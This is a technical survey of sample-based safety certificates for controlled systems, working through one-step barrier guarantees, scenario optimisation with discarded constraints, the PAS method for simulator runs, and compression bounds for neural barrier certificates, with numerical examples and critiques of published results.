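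Let the safe set be the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, the state x moves to x/2 if it is at least 0.01, and otherwise leaves the safe set. Of the states in the interval, 99% are certain to stay safe for one step. But every run leaves by the eighth step, because even a run from x = 1 reaches 0.0078 after seven. If starting states are uniformly distributed, 1% of runs have failed after one step, 2% after two, 4% after three and 100% after eight.

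Here the exempt states make up only 1% of the safe set, but after seven steps the dynamics have carried every run that is still in the set to one of them.

With 22,300 samples, the paired test would almost certainly reject this system, because about 223 of the sampled steps would leave the safe set. But if the system left the safe set only from states below 1/22,300, the test would accept it about 37% of the time, even though every run would fail within 16 steps. Detecting an exit region that takes 20 steps longer to reach requires about a million times as many samples.

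Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not ensure safety for every trajectory. In the halving example, no trajectory is safe. They also argue that whenever the system is in the safe set, its current state is very probably not exempt, with probability measured by volume. That is correct for a state drawn uniformly from the safe set, but the distribution of a running system's state need not be uniform. The user also cannot check whether the current state is exempt, because the certificate limits the size of the exempt set but does not identify its location.

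One-step guarantees do extend to many steps under a further assumption. Let ε be the average one-step exit probability for states drawn uniformly from the safe set. Suppose that, at every step, the system is at most k times as likely to be in any given part of the safe set as a uniform draw. Then the probability of leaving within T steps is at most kTε. With ε = 0.0025, k = 1 and T = 20, the bound is 5%. In the halving example, k doubles at every step, so the bound soon becomes useless. Certifying k requires knowing how the system moves over many steps, which independent single-step samples do not show without further assumptions.

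The length of a time step also matters. Seven of the nine test systems advance by only 0.01 time units per step, so their states barely move. In the system with the rare disturbances, the safe set is a disc of radius 0.8, and the state never moves by more than 0.017 in one step. A band of that width along the edge takes up 4.2% of the disc, so at least 95.8% of the states could not leave in one step even if the system always moved straight towards the edge. The certified statement, which exempts 5% of the states, therefore follows from the step size alone and does not show whether the system tends to move inwards or outwards.

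### Barriers fitted without a guarantee

Many learning methods use the barrier conditions only as a training signal. *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023) trains a neural network barrier on transitions the policy collects, minimising how much the network violates the conditions. It applies the invariance condition over several steps instead of one, to balance systematic error in the learned barrier against random error. The policy learns to satisfy the barrier's conditions, and neither the barrier nor the policy needs a model of the dynamics.

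The paper reports almost no safety violations in classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving. This is evidence that the trained policies behave well in those tests. It does not bound ε for new transitions, because training minimises violations on the same data that would have to serve as test data, and successive transitions from one run are not independent.

A developer could still obtain a bound after training, once the policy and barrier are fixed. If 2,760 fresh, independent transitions contain no violation, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that a new transition from the same distribution violates the step condition with probability at most 0.0025. This bound does not depend on the size of the network, because the developer did not use these transitions to choose the network. If the developer used the same data for both training and certification,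 the VC bound for a network with a VC dimension of 10,000 would require about 194 million transitions.

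## Certifying a policy from simulator runs and costs

A certifier who samples whole runs instead of single steps gets a guarantee for the full horizon without having to add up one-step guarantees. Probably approximate safety (PAS) takes this approach. Singh and Easwaran designed it for a certifier who has a fixed policy, a black-box simulator and a cost signal, but no model and no list of unsafe states.

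### The problem PAS sets out to solve

PAS counts a run as safe if its discounted total cost C is at most α, where

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹c_H₋₁

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Discounting makes the rule more lenient towards late harm. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 10, α is 20 and γ is 0.99. A run that is unsafe from the start can have two unsafe steps in a row without exceeding α. An unsafe step at time 100 adds only 3.7 to the total, so a run that first becomes unsafe then can have five in a row.

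Singh and Easwaran pose two problems. In the simpler one, the certifier chooses a confidence 1−β and wants the smallest ε for which a new run is safe with probability at least 1−ε. In the harder one, the certifier also wants a barrier region within which generated runs meet the same limit with the same probability.

The barrier is a linear function of the state,

h(x) = v·x + b,

with one weight in v for each state variable and a constant b. The number of parameters m is therefore one more than the number of state variables that h uses. With two variables, the states with h ≥ 0 are those on one side of a straight line.

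To choose v and b, PAS looks at recorded steps that begin inside the region. The complete problem is:

- Minimise, over v and b, the largest value of −h(x') among all next states x' of states x with h(x) ≥ 0.
- Subject to this constraint: with probability at least 1−ε, the states of a new run that lie inside the region have a total discounted cost of at most α.

The objective minimises −h, and so raises h, at the end point of the worst recorded step, which is the one that starts inside the region and ends at the lowest value of h. Once that value is zero or more, every recorded step that starts in the region also ends in it, so the recorded data satisfy the step condition.

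### Replacing a probability with samples

A chance-constrained problem has a constraint that must hold only with a given probability. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) traces such problems to work on heating oil in the 1950s. They are usually hard to solve, because the set of acceptable solutions is seldom convex and evaluating the constraint requires the distribution of the uncertain quantity. Here that is the distribution of runs, which a black-box simulator does not reveal.

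A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software finds it reliably. A chance constraint can make a problem non-convex even when the constraint for each outcome is convex, because the solver may choose which outcomes violate the constraint.

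Scenario optimisation replaces the probability with N independent samples, called scenarios. The solver must satisfy the constraint for every sample and ignores all other outcomes. Theory then bounds the probability that a new outcome violates the constraint.

Campi and Garatti illustrate the method with the problem of finding the smallest x that is at least as large as a random number δ with probability 80%, where δ is uniform between 0 and 1. The exact answer is 0.8. With 15 samples, the scenario solution is the largest sample, which averages 0.94. It falls below 0.8 only if all 15 samples do, which has a probability of 3.5%. The solution therefore very likely meets the 80% requirement, but it is much more cautious than necessary.

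Discarding samples reduces the excess caution. With 552 samples, the solver can drop the 93 largest and use the next largest. The probability of ending below 0.8 is still about 3.5%, but the solution now averages 0.83.

In a larger example, Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve to 2,000 data points and find the narrowest strip around it that contains all of them. Discarding 90 points reduces the strip's width from 6.08 to 2.06, but raises the upper bound on the probability that a new point falls outside from 1.7% to 9.7%. The discarded points are 4.5% of the data, so the bound is about twice the observed rate. It is higher because it holds with very high confidence, 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ for each strip, and because it allows the curve and the discarded points to be chosen after seeing the data.

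### The theorem of Campi and Garatti

Let m be the number of parameters the solver chooses, N the number of samples and k the number discarded. Write (a choose b) for the number of ways to pick b items out of a. If

(k+m−1 choose k) × Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to i = k+m−1, then with confidence at least 1−β a new sample violates the constraint at the computed solution with probability at most ε.

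The theorem has four conditions:

- **Convexity.** For each possible sample, the parameter values that satisfy its constraint form a closed convex set. The function to be minimised is convex too.
- **Independence.** The samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new one.
- **A unique solution.** Any finite set of the constraints leaves room for a solution, and exactly one solution is best.
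- **Violated discards.** The final solution violates all k discarded constraints.

The certifier needs no knowledge of the distribution and may use any rule to pick the discarded samples, including a greedy one that removes whichever sample helps most at the moment. The proof explains why the rule does not matter:

1. Fix k samples in advance and compute the solution from the other N−k.
2. If a new sample violates this solution with probability v, then all k set-aside samples violate it with probability vᵏ, because they played no part in choosing it.
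3. An earlier theorem limits how likely a large v is for a solution with m parameters computed from N−k samples.
4. Combining the two results bounds the chance that this particular choice of k samples gives a bad solution.
5. Adding up the bound over all (N choose k) possible choices covers every rule for making the choice.

In the running example, suppose the certifier wants the smallest R such that |x| stays within R throughout every sampled run. This is a convex problem with m = 1, so the condition reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound from the first section. A thousand runs at 99% confidence again give ceilings of 0.0046 with no discards and about 0.010 with three. If the certifier instead fits both ends of the interval separately, m is 2 and the ceilings rise to 0.0066 and 0.0135.

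The factor in front of the sum is about 4.6 million for m = 5 and k = 100, but it affects ε only through a logarithm. With N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, it raises the ceiling from about 0.015 to 0.019. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) removes the factor. Its procedure solves the problem repeatedly and discards samples in batches, so k has to be a multiple of m. The final solution no longer has to violate every discarded constraint.

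The theorem applies to a value of k fixed beforehand. A certifier who wants to compare several values has to add up their failure probabilities, as Campi and Garatti did for the ten strips they fitted, at 10⁻¹⁰ each. In PAS, k is the number of sampled runs that turn out to be unsafe, so it could take any of about 10,000 values when N is 10,000. Allowing for all of them means dividing β by 10,000. For 1,560 unsafe runs, this lowers the guaranteed safety probability from 0.824 to 0.816. (The Clopper–Pearson bound needs no such allowance when the certifier only counts unsafe runs and fits nothing to them.)

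### Why convexity and the number of parameters matter

In a convex problem with m parameters, at most m samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others does not change it. In the running example, the single parameter R depends only on the run with the largest |x|. A solution that depends on few samples has little room to overfit, so it also holds for most new samples.

Without convexity, the solution for a single parameter can depend on many samples. Suppose the solver must find the smallest x ≥ 0 that is at least 1 away from every sampled point, and the samples are 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The answer is 4.5. Removing the sample at 0.5 would change it to 0, removing the one at 2 would change it to 1.5, and removing the one at 3.5 would change it to 3. The solution therefore depends on all three samples, and it would depend on more if the sequence continued at the same spacing.

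According to Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, no bound is available for non-convex problems in general before the data arrive, because the solution may depend on all N samples. Bounds can be computed afterwards, but finding the samples that affect the solution may require removing them one at a time and re-solving the problem.

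These later bounds use the complexity s, the smallest number of samples from which the solver would reconstruct the same solution. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a software package for convex scenario problems, give the formula. The ceiling is ε = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/N) × Σ (i choose s) tⁱ⁻ˢ = (N choose s) tᴺ⁻ˢ,

with the sum running from i = s to N−1.

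The gain can be large when m is large. For example, a linear barrier for a humanoid robot with 376 state variables has m = 377. If the conditions of the theorem hold, with N = 10,000, β = 10⁻⁵ and no discards, the bound fixed in advance is about 0.046. If only ten samples then turn out to determine the solution, the later bound is about 0.0036.

Testing a finished solution on fresh samples, as at the end of the previous section, also works when the problem is not convex. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a neural network policy on sampled starts and disturbances, then verifies it. If verification finds failures, they are added to the training scenarios, the policy is trained again, and verification restarts from scratch. The guarantee covers only the final policy that passes.

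PAS relies on the 2010 theorem, although PAS's constraint on v and b is not convex in general. If a run has three unsafe states at a cost of 10 each and α is 20, the barrier only needs to exclude any one of them. The parameters that exclude a given state form a convex set, but the union of the three sets usually isn't convex.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm of Singh and Easwaran first collects and filters the runs, then adjusts the barrier:

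1. Choose v and b so that h ≥ 0 on the starting states, and let the region consist of those states.
2. Run the policy N times in the simulator, recording states and costs.
3. Compute the discounted cost of each run and discard every run above α. The number discarded is k.
4. Pool the states of the remaining N−k runs, and list for each state the states that followed it.
5. Find the pooled states with h ≥ 0 and add them to the region.
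6. Among the successors of those states, find the one with the lowest h, provided that h is zero or negative there.
7. Change v and b by a small gradient step that raises h at that successor.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the region.

Because h is linear, the gradient step adds a small multiple of the worst successor x' to v and the same multiple of 1 to b.

In the running example, let h(x) = 0.5 − x, so v = −1, b = 0.5 and the region contains every state up to 0.5. A recorded step goes from 0.4 to 0.6, where h is −0.1. An update with step size 0.1 changes v to −1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.94 and b to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Now h(0.6) is 0.036, and the region extends to about 0.638. In the next round, recorded states between 0.5 and 0.638 also count as inside, and one of their successors may lie beyond the new edge.

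The region thus tends to grow outwards from the starting states until no recorded step leaves it. Costs affect the region only through step 3, where they determine which runs remain.

The algorithm returns the region as a list of recorded states, not the whole half-space where h ≥ 0. As printed, the algorithm never removes a state from the list, so a state that an early version of h included stays in the region even if the final h is negative there. For the navigation task, Singh and Easwaran draw the region as a polygon by joining the outermost states on the list.

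Most of the work lies in step 2, where the runs are independent and can be spread over many computers.

### The short formula for ε

Solving the theorem's inequality for ε requires numerical software. Campi and Garatti also give a simpler condition, which replaces the sum and the factor in front of it by upper bounds:

k ≤ εN − m + 1 − √(2εN × ln((εN)ᵐ⁻¹/β))

With m = 1 and L = ln(1/β), this becomes k ≤ εN − √(2εNL). The smallest ε that satisfies it is

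ε = (1/N) × [k + L + √(L² + 2kL)],

which is the formula Singh and Easwaran use, capped at 1. They describe it as a lower bound on ε, meaning the smallest value for which the theorem gives a guarantee. For the certifier it is a ceiling on the violation probability.

For N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, L is 11.51. If no run is unsafe, the formula gives ε = 2L/N = 0.0023. The exact calculation for clean runs gives half of that, 0.00115. With 100 unsafe runs the result is

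ε = (100 + 11.51 + √(132.5 + 2302.6))/10,000 = 0.0161,

compared with an observed rate of 0.01.

Singh and Easwaran state the formula for m up to 5, but it contains no m and is the m = 1 case of the full inequality. This makes little difference in their experiments. For the least safe navigation policy, which has m = 5, the full inequality would give a safety probability of about 0.329 instead of 0.333. For the better mountain-car policy, with m = 2, it would give 0.822 instead of 0.824. With the 377 parameters of the humanoid example, however, the short formula would still give 0.0023 for clean runs, a twentieth of the value the theorem supports. Prashant and Easwaran use a different short formula, which includes the number of parameters, in their 2026 extension of PAS.

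The weights v and the constant b do not appear in the formula either, so the next section discusses whether ε describes the region at all or only the policy.

### Three tasks and six policies

Singh and Easwaran tested PAS on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation.** An agent has to reach a goal without entering an ellipse that lies in its way. Each step inside the ellipse costs 10, and the barrier has five parameters.
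- **Mountain car.** The car on a hill from the third section has to reach the top. Each step below −0.95 costs 10, and the barrier has two parameters.
- **Cart-pole.** A cart has to balance a pole while staying between −1 and 1. Each step outside costs 5, and the barrier has two parameters.

For each task, Singh and Easwaran trained two policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Both policies lost reward for entering the unsafe area. They trained one policy longer than the other, and call the longer-trained policy safe and the other unsafe. They repeated the sampling with five random seeds and report averages, with β = 10⁻⁵ throughout.

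The table gives the results for 10,000 runs and α = 20. The numbers of unsafe runs are worked back from the short formula, and the last column gives the number of states in the barrier region that lie inside the unsafe area.

| Task | Training steps | Safety probability | Unsafe runs (approx.) | Region states in the unsafe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 100,000 | 0.333 | 6,280 | 54,641 |
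| Navigation | 500,000 | 0.997 | 4 | 2,431 |
| Mountain car | 1 million | 0.303 | 6,570 | 11,218 |
| Mountain car | 5 million | 0.824 | 1,560 | 9,433 |
| Cart-pole | 300,000 | 0.141 | 8,150 | 16,287 |
| Cart-pole | 1 million | 0.984 | 100 | 783 |

For the last policy, the text of the paper gives 0.987 instead of 0.984, which would correspond to about 75 unsafe runs.

For the better mountain-car policy, a safety probability of 0.824 means ε = 0.176, so εN is 1,760. The formula then gives k = 1,760 − √(2 × 11.51 × 1,760), or about 1,560. Roughly one run in six exceeded the cost threshold, even though Singh and Easwaran call this policy safe. About 84.4% of the observed runs were safe, and the certificate guarantees 82.4%.

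The higher probabilities of the longer-trained policies are weak empirical support for the method, although Singh and Easwaran cite them as support. For a given N and β, the formula depends only on k, so any policy with fewer unsafe runs automatically receives a higher safety probability. The experiments do confirm that more training reduced the number of unsafe runs, but a test of the certificate itself would compare each ceiling with the share of unsafe runs in a fresh sample. Singh and Easwaran drew a second set of 10,000 runs for the pictures of the regions, but they report no such comparison.

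### What the barrier regions look like

With m = 2, the barrier in the mountain-car and cart-pole tasks has one weight and one constant, so it can depend on only one variable. Singh and Easwaran draw both regions along the horizontal position. A barrier that depends only on position gives a car at −0.9 the same value whether it is rolling towards the unsafe area or away from it, although it is about to enter only in the first case.

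A linear function of position also divides the track at a single point, so it cannot exclude the unsafe positions at both ends without also excluding the middle. The published cart-pole region has two ends because Singh and Easwaran take the smallest and largest positions among the states on the algorithm's list. Its limits therefore depend partly on where the retained runs went. For the better cart-pole policy, one end lies at the boundary of the unsafe area and the other slightly beyond it. For the two less-trained policies, the mountain-car and cart-pole regions cover the whole range of possible positions, including everything unsafe.

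All six regions contain unsafe states, because a run can spend a few steps in the unsafe area and still cost no more than α. The algorithm keeps such a run and can add its unsafe states to the region. The better mountain-car policy has about 8,440 kept runs, so a single unsafe step in most of them would nearly account for its 9,433 unsafe states.

The count for the less-trained navigation policy is harder to explain. Its roughly 3,720 retained runs would need to average about 15 unsafe steps each to supply 54,641 states. With a cost of 10 per unsafe step and α = 20, they could have that many only if discounting is strong or the unsafe steps come very late. The count may instead include states from the second set of runs, which also contains unsafe runs.

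The counts are also hard to compare between policies, because the paper does not relate them to the total number of states in each region. In the mountain-car task, longer training reduced the number of unsafe runs by about three quarters but the number of unsafe states in the region by only 16%. The algorithm discards unsafe runs before it builds the region, so a better policy leaves more runs to build it from, and each can add a few unsafe states.

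### More runs and fewer discards

In all three tasks, the guaranteed safety probability rises with the number of sampled runs but changes little beyond about 5,000, as the formula predicts. If the share of unsafe runs stays at 15.6%, as for the better mountain-car policy, the guaranteed probability is 0.771 with 1,000 runs, 0.815 with 5,000 and 0.824 with 10,000. It would be 0.838 with 100,000 runs and could not exceed 0.844, the share of safe runs. Beyond a few thousand runs, almost all of the shortfall from 1 is due to the policy's unsafe runs.

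The levelling off therefore does not give a general rule for how many runs to collect. For a policy with no unsafe runs, going from 5,000 to 10,000 runs halves ε from 0.0046 to 0.0023. This change is too small to see on a plot of safety probabilities from 0 to 1, but it matters to an engineer who needs a failure rate of one in a thousand. Reaching that rate with the short formula takes about 23,000 runs, all of them safe.

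The results also depend heavily on α. For the less-trained navigation policy, the safety probability is around 0.2 at α = 15, 0.333 at α = 20 and around 0.72 at α = 30. A safety probability from PAS is hard to interpret without the cost per step, the discount factor and the threshold.

Singh and Easwaran tested the effect of k, the number of discarded runs, in the navigation task by increasing it from a small value to the actual number of unsafe runs. At k = 100, the formula gives the less-trained policy a safety probability of about 0.984 for every α, although thousands of its runs are unsafe. The probability then falls as k grows and stops changing once all unsafe runs are discarded.

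Singh and Easwaran warn that the values for smaller k are incorrect. This is because the theorem requires its solution to satisfy all N−k remaining constraints. In a genuine scenario problem, the solver would ensure this by changing the parameters. The PAS algorithm has no step that changes them, so it can meet the constraints only by discarding every unsafe run. The certifier therefore cannot choose k and must report the full number of unsafe runs.

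One figure in the ablation does not fit the formula. For α = 30, the paper reports 6,000 unsafe runs and a safety probability of about 0.72, but the formula gives 0.36 for 6,000 unsafe runs and 0.72 for about 2,550. Most likely, 6,000 was the largest k tried for that threshold, and the curve had levelled off well before it. For the longer-trained policy, at most 100 runs were unsafe even at α = 15, and the safety probability stayed high for every threshold.

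## Whether the bound applies to the region or only to the policy

Singh and Easwaran attach the certified probability to the barrier region. They write that because the region is invariant, its guarantees "would also apply to any trajectory within the region". The equations of PAS support only the weaker claim that a new run from the usual starting distribution has a total cost of at most α with probability at least 1−ε.

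### A formula without the barrier

The ε that PAS reports does not depend on the barrier. Its formula uses only the number of runs N, the number of unsafe runs k, and β, and the algorithm counts the unsafe runs before it fits anything. With N = 10,000, k = 100 and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.0161 whether the algorithm uses the fitted barrier, another barrier or the constant h = 1, or skips the fitting altogether.

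The formula follows from the count alone. If each run fails with probability ε, the number of failures in N runs averages εN. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how likely a count is to fall far below its average, gives

P(at most k failures) ≤ exp(−(εN − k)²/(2εN)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to β, and writing L for ln(1/β), we get

(εN − k)² = 2εN × L.

This is a quadratic equation in εN, and dividing its larger root by N gives the PAS formula. The derivation uses no region or optimisation, and would work equally well for the bias of a coin.

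The exact binomial calculation gives a lower ceiling from the same count. With no failures, the Chernoff bound is exp(−εN/2), while the true probability (1−ε)ᴺ is close to exp(−εN), so the PAS ceiling is twice the exact one. With 100 failures, the exact ceiling is 0.0149 instead of 0.0161. The gap is wider for bad policies. The guaranteed safety probability would rise from 0.141 to about 0.169 for the half-trained cart-pole policy, and from 0.333 to about 0.352 for the half-trained navigation policy. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) makes a similar change to an earlier method that counts violating runs, using the binomial calculation in place of the discarding theorem because the result is tighter.

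### Whether the discarding theorem can help

The theorem of Campi and Garatti applies to a fitted solution, so it could give the region a guarantee, but only if the constraints are convex, the best solution is unique, and the solution violates every discarded constraint. PAS as formulated meets none of these conditions in general.

The lack of convexity noted in the previous section occurs even in one dimension. Suppose a run starts at 0 and visits −1 and 1, at a cost of 10 each, with a threshold α of 15 and no discounting.

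| Barrier | Unsafe states inside | Cost inside | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) = x + 0.5 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| h(x) = −x + 0.5 | −1 | 10 | Yes |
| Halfway between them: h(x) = 0.5 | −1 and 1 | 20 | No |

A convex set that contains the first two barriers would have to contain the third.

The problem also has no optimal solution. PAS minimises the largest value of −h at the next states, which is −b for a constant barrier h = b. The problem sets no upper limit on b, so this value can be made arbitrarily low. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds, so its output is not an optimum.

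The theorem requires every discarded run to violate its constraint at the final solution. If a discarded run has a total cost of 30, of which only 10 arises inside the final region, then with α = 20 it satisfies its constraint and the requirement fails. All k constraints are certain to be violated only if the region contains enough of each discarded run's costly states, as the whole state space does.

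If the conditions held, the theorem would give the ceiling of about 0.019 mentioned earlier for N = 10,000, m = 5 and k = 100. This is the value at which (104 choose 4) times the binomial probability of at most 104 failures equals 10⁻⁵. Campi and Garatti's short condition is looser and gives 0.0227 for m = 5. At the PAS value of 0.0161, the left-hand side of the theorem's inequality is about 4 instead of 10⁻⁵, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. So 0.0161 is a valid ceiling for a plain count, but not for a solution with five fitted parameters.

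### A constraint that every region meets

The cost constraint also does not restrict the region. After the algorithm discards the unsafe runs, every remaining run has a total cost of at most α. Costs are never negative, so the cost a run incurs inside a region is at most its total cost. Every remaining run therefore meets its constraint for every choice of v and b, even when the region is the whole space. The constant function h = 1 also passes the step condition, so no condition in PAS excludes it.

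The same inequality makes one statement about the region true. For a new run from the usual starts, the cost inside the returned region exceeds α with probability at most ε, because the total cost does so with probability at most ε. But this holds for any other region as well. (Singh and Easwaran's last restatement of the theorem has an inequality the wrong way round, which would make 1−ε an upper limit on safety. This looks like a misprint.)

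Runs that start inside the region are not necessarily safe. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs cross a slippery patch, 50 of them recover, and the other 50 are the only unsafe runs. With k = 50, PAS gives ε = 0.0097. Before building the region, the algorithm discards the 50 failures, which are the only data showing that the patch is dangerous. It keeps the 50 recoveries, whose states can place the patch inside the region. A run that starts on the patch then fails about half the time, even though the certificate is correct for the usual starts.

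ε also does not limit how often a new run leaves the region, because it concerns only the cost constraint, while exits affect the objective. Even if none of the recorded steps leaves the final region, they are not an independent test, because the algorithm chose the barrier to keep those steps inside.

### What survives

PAS gives a sound upper bound on the policy's overall failure rate for the chosen simulator, starting distribution, horizon and cost threshold. The bound requires independent runs and a cost signal, but not convexity or a barrier. A certifier who wants only this bound can count the unsafe runs and use the binomial calculation.

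At best, the region describes where the policy goes when it does not fail. An engineer can use it to see how close the low-cost runs come to an obstacle, or which parts of the state space they never visit.

New runs would turn this description into a guarantee. After fixing the region, the certifier draws 10,000 new runs and counts those that leave the region or have a cost above α. If there are none, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the probability that another run leaves the region or has a cost above α is at most 0.00115. The second set of runs that Singh and Easwaran used for their pictures would have been enough for this test. To support a claim about runs that start inside the region, the certifier must also draw the starting states from the region. In the example above, such a test would expose the slippery patch if a noticeable share of the starting states lay in it.

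### Bounds without convexity

A bound can cover a fitted barrier using fresh runs, or using the training runs themselves if it accounts for how strongly they influenced the result. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) allows any fixed rule that turns samples into a decision, provided the decision satisfies every sampled constraint. The rule may be a numerical algorithm that stops short of the optimum, and the constraints need not be convex.

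After computing the decision, the user looks for a subset of s samples from which the rule would have produced the same decision. The bound then follows from a counting argument:

1. Fix s of the N samples in advance and compute the decision from them alone.
2. The other N−s samples had no influence on this decision. If its violation probability is above ε, they all satisfy it with probability at most (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ˢ.
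3. The data could have singled out any of (N choose s) subsets, so multiply by that number.
4. The size s could be anything from 0 to N−1, so give each size an equal share β/N of the allowed error.

The ceiling is the ε for which (N choose s)(1−ε)ᴺ⁻ˢ = β/N. With 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, it is 5.4% if six samples determine the decision (s = 6) and 7.7% if eleven do (s = 11). The subset doesn't have to be the smallest possible, though a larger one gives a higher ceiling. Campi and colleagues suggest finding a subset by removing samples one at a time, as mentioned in the previous section. This requires N new solutions, which takes a lot of computation when each one means training a neural network.

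A subset that reproduces the result is called a compression set. The bound improves if the selection has a property called preference, which means that removing unselected samples never changes the selection (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026, *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*). The bound then comes from the equation that the previous section gave for the complexity s, and the two figures above fall from 5.4% to 3.1% and from 7.7% to 4.0%.

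Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that preference alone cannot give a better bound. In their worst case, the samples are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the procedure sorts them and keeps the smallest ones as long as each is below a threshold. They set the thresholds just above the ceilings. Every data set from which the procedure leaves out a number then exceeds its ceiling, and they can bring the total probability of drawing such a data set as close to β as they like. A tighter guarantee therefore needs further information, such as convexity.

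Ordinary neural network training does not have the preference property. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that gives any training algorithm this property. The loop trains on a small subset of the samples, finds the remaining sample that most violates a given requirement, adds it to the subset and trains again. It stops when all remaining samples meet the requirement, and the final subset is the compression set.

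In the running example, suppose the algorithm sets R to the largest |x| in its training runs, and the desired property is that a run stays within R. The loop adds the run with the largest |x| and stops, because every other run now stays within R, so the compression set has one member. For a thousand runs and 99% confidence, the ceiling is 0.0090, compared with 0.0046 from the convex theorem with m = 1. The ceiling is higher here because we learn only afterwards that one run determined the result.

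Paccagnan and colleagues argue that holding data back for testing makes the design worse, and show this on a digit-recognition task. Their argument is convincing when data are scarce. But a certifier with a simulator can usually generate more runs for a separate test, which takes computing time but no training data.

### Neural certificates trained on whole runs

Rickard, Abate and Margellos apply compression to neural-network barrier certificates. Their samples are whole runs, and their bound limits how often a new run violates the certificate's conditions.

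The conditions on starting and unsafe states are the usual ones, but a limit on how far h can fall in one step replaces the step condition. In a run of T steps, each fall must be less than 1/T of the gap between h's lowest value on starting states and its highest value on unsafe states. The falls then total less than the gap, so the run stays safe for all T steps.

This bound depends on which h the training finds. In the running example, the gap for h(x) = 1.5 − |x| is 1.8, so over 20 steps h may fall by at most 1.8/20 = 0.09 per step. A single push of 0.3 can exceed that, so most runs break the condition although none is unsafe. A function that equals 1 up to |x| = 1.5 and then drops to −1 at |x| = 2 meets the condition on every run. For the same policy and runs, the certificate's violation probability is therefore near 1 with the first function and zero with the second. PAS would give the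 same ε for both.

Training builds the compression set as it goes:

1. Adjust the network until h has the right sign on a dense grid of starting and unsafe states. This step needs no runs.
2. Find the run that breaks the condition on falls most severely, and compare it with the worst run already in the compression set.
3. If the two call for changes to the network in conflicting directions, follow the new run and add it to the set. Otherwise follow the run already in the set.
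4. Repeat until the largest violation stops improving.
5. If some runs still break the condition, move the whole compression set out of the training data, keep counting its members, and start again with the rest.

The proof first shows that if a new run breaks the conditions, adding it to the data would change the certificate, and therefore the compression set. It then uses compression theory to bound the probability of such a change in terms of the size of the set. Neither the number of network weights nor the number of state variables appears in the bound.

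A rerun on the compression set alone must return the same network, so it must also stop in the same round. The printed stopping rule uses the largest violation among all runs, which can be higher than the largest in the compression set, so the rerun might stop in a different round. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would remove this doubt.

### What the certificate costs

Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵ in the following tests, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The direct count applies the binomial calculation to the number of unsafe runs and produces no certificate.

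| System | ε for the certificate | ε from the direct count | Time for the certificate | Time for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, always safe | 0.044 | 0.011 | 7,490 s | 6.0 s |
| Eight variables, always safe | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.28 s | 2.3 s |
| Two variables, some runs unsafe | 0.387 | 0.038 | 32,360 s | 4.4 s |

The bounds differ because the compression sets differ in size. The formula implies a compression set of about 15 of the 1,000 runs for the bound of 0.044, and one or two runs for the bound of 0.019. The eight-variable system is easier, probably because its starting and unsafe sets are easy to separate. In the other system, runs move towards the unsafe set before they turn away.

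In the third test, about 1.3% of runs entered the unsafe set, but the certificate's upper bound was 38.7%, which corresponds to a compression set of about 300 runs. Each time training fails to satisfy all the runs, it moves the whole current set out of the data, including safe runs. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is not tight, and an engineer can learn little from it about a system that fails this rarely.

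Testing the certificates on fresh runs would give a much smaller ε. For the always-safe system with two variables, Rickard and colleagues generated additional runs, and none violated the certificate's conditions. With 1,000 such runs, the binomial upper bound for the certificate would be 0.0115, the same as for the direct count and about a quarter of 0.044. This test also would not depend on the stopping rule.

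The method needs less data than Lipschitz arguments. For a two-variable model of an electric motor, a rival method needed 257,149 sampled transitions for a certificate with 99% confidence, while Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 runs and obtained ε = 0.01 at the same confidence. The rival method's guarantee is stronger, because it covers every run from the starting set, while theirs allows up to one run in a hundred to fail. But for a system with four variables, the rival method would have had a useless confidence of about 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples, while the compression bound was 0.020 with 1,000 runs.

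### Continuous time

Physical systems also move between the recorded instants, and a run could break the conditions there unnoticed. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, close this gap by tightening the limit on how fast h may fall. The extra margin is

d = t̄ × M_f × (M_h × L_f + M_f × L_h),

where t̄ is the longest interval between recorded states, M_f the highest speed of the system, and M_h the steepest slope of h. L_f and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the system's velocity and of the slope of h. If all four constants equal 1 and the system is recorded every 0.01 time units, the margin is 0.02, and recording twice as often halves it.

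For a two-variable jet-engine model, 1,000 runs gave ε = 0.0149 with 99% confidence in about six minutes. Direct counting would give 0.0046 from 1,000 runs without a failure. With four variables and only 100 runs, ε was 0.2145 at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, about twice the 0.109 that direct counting would give from 100 runs without a failure.

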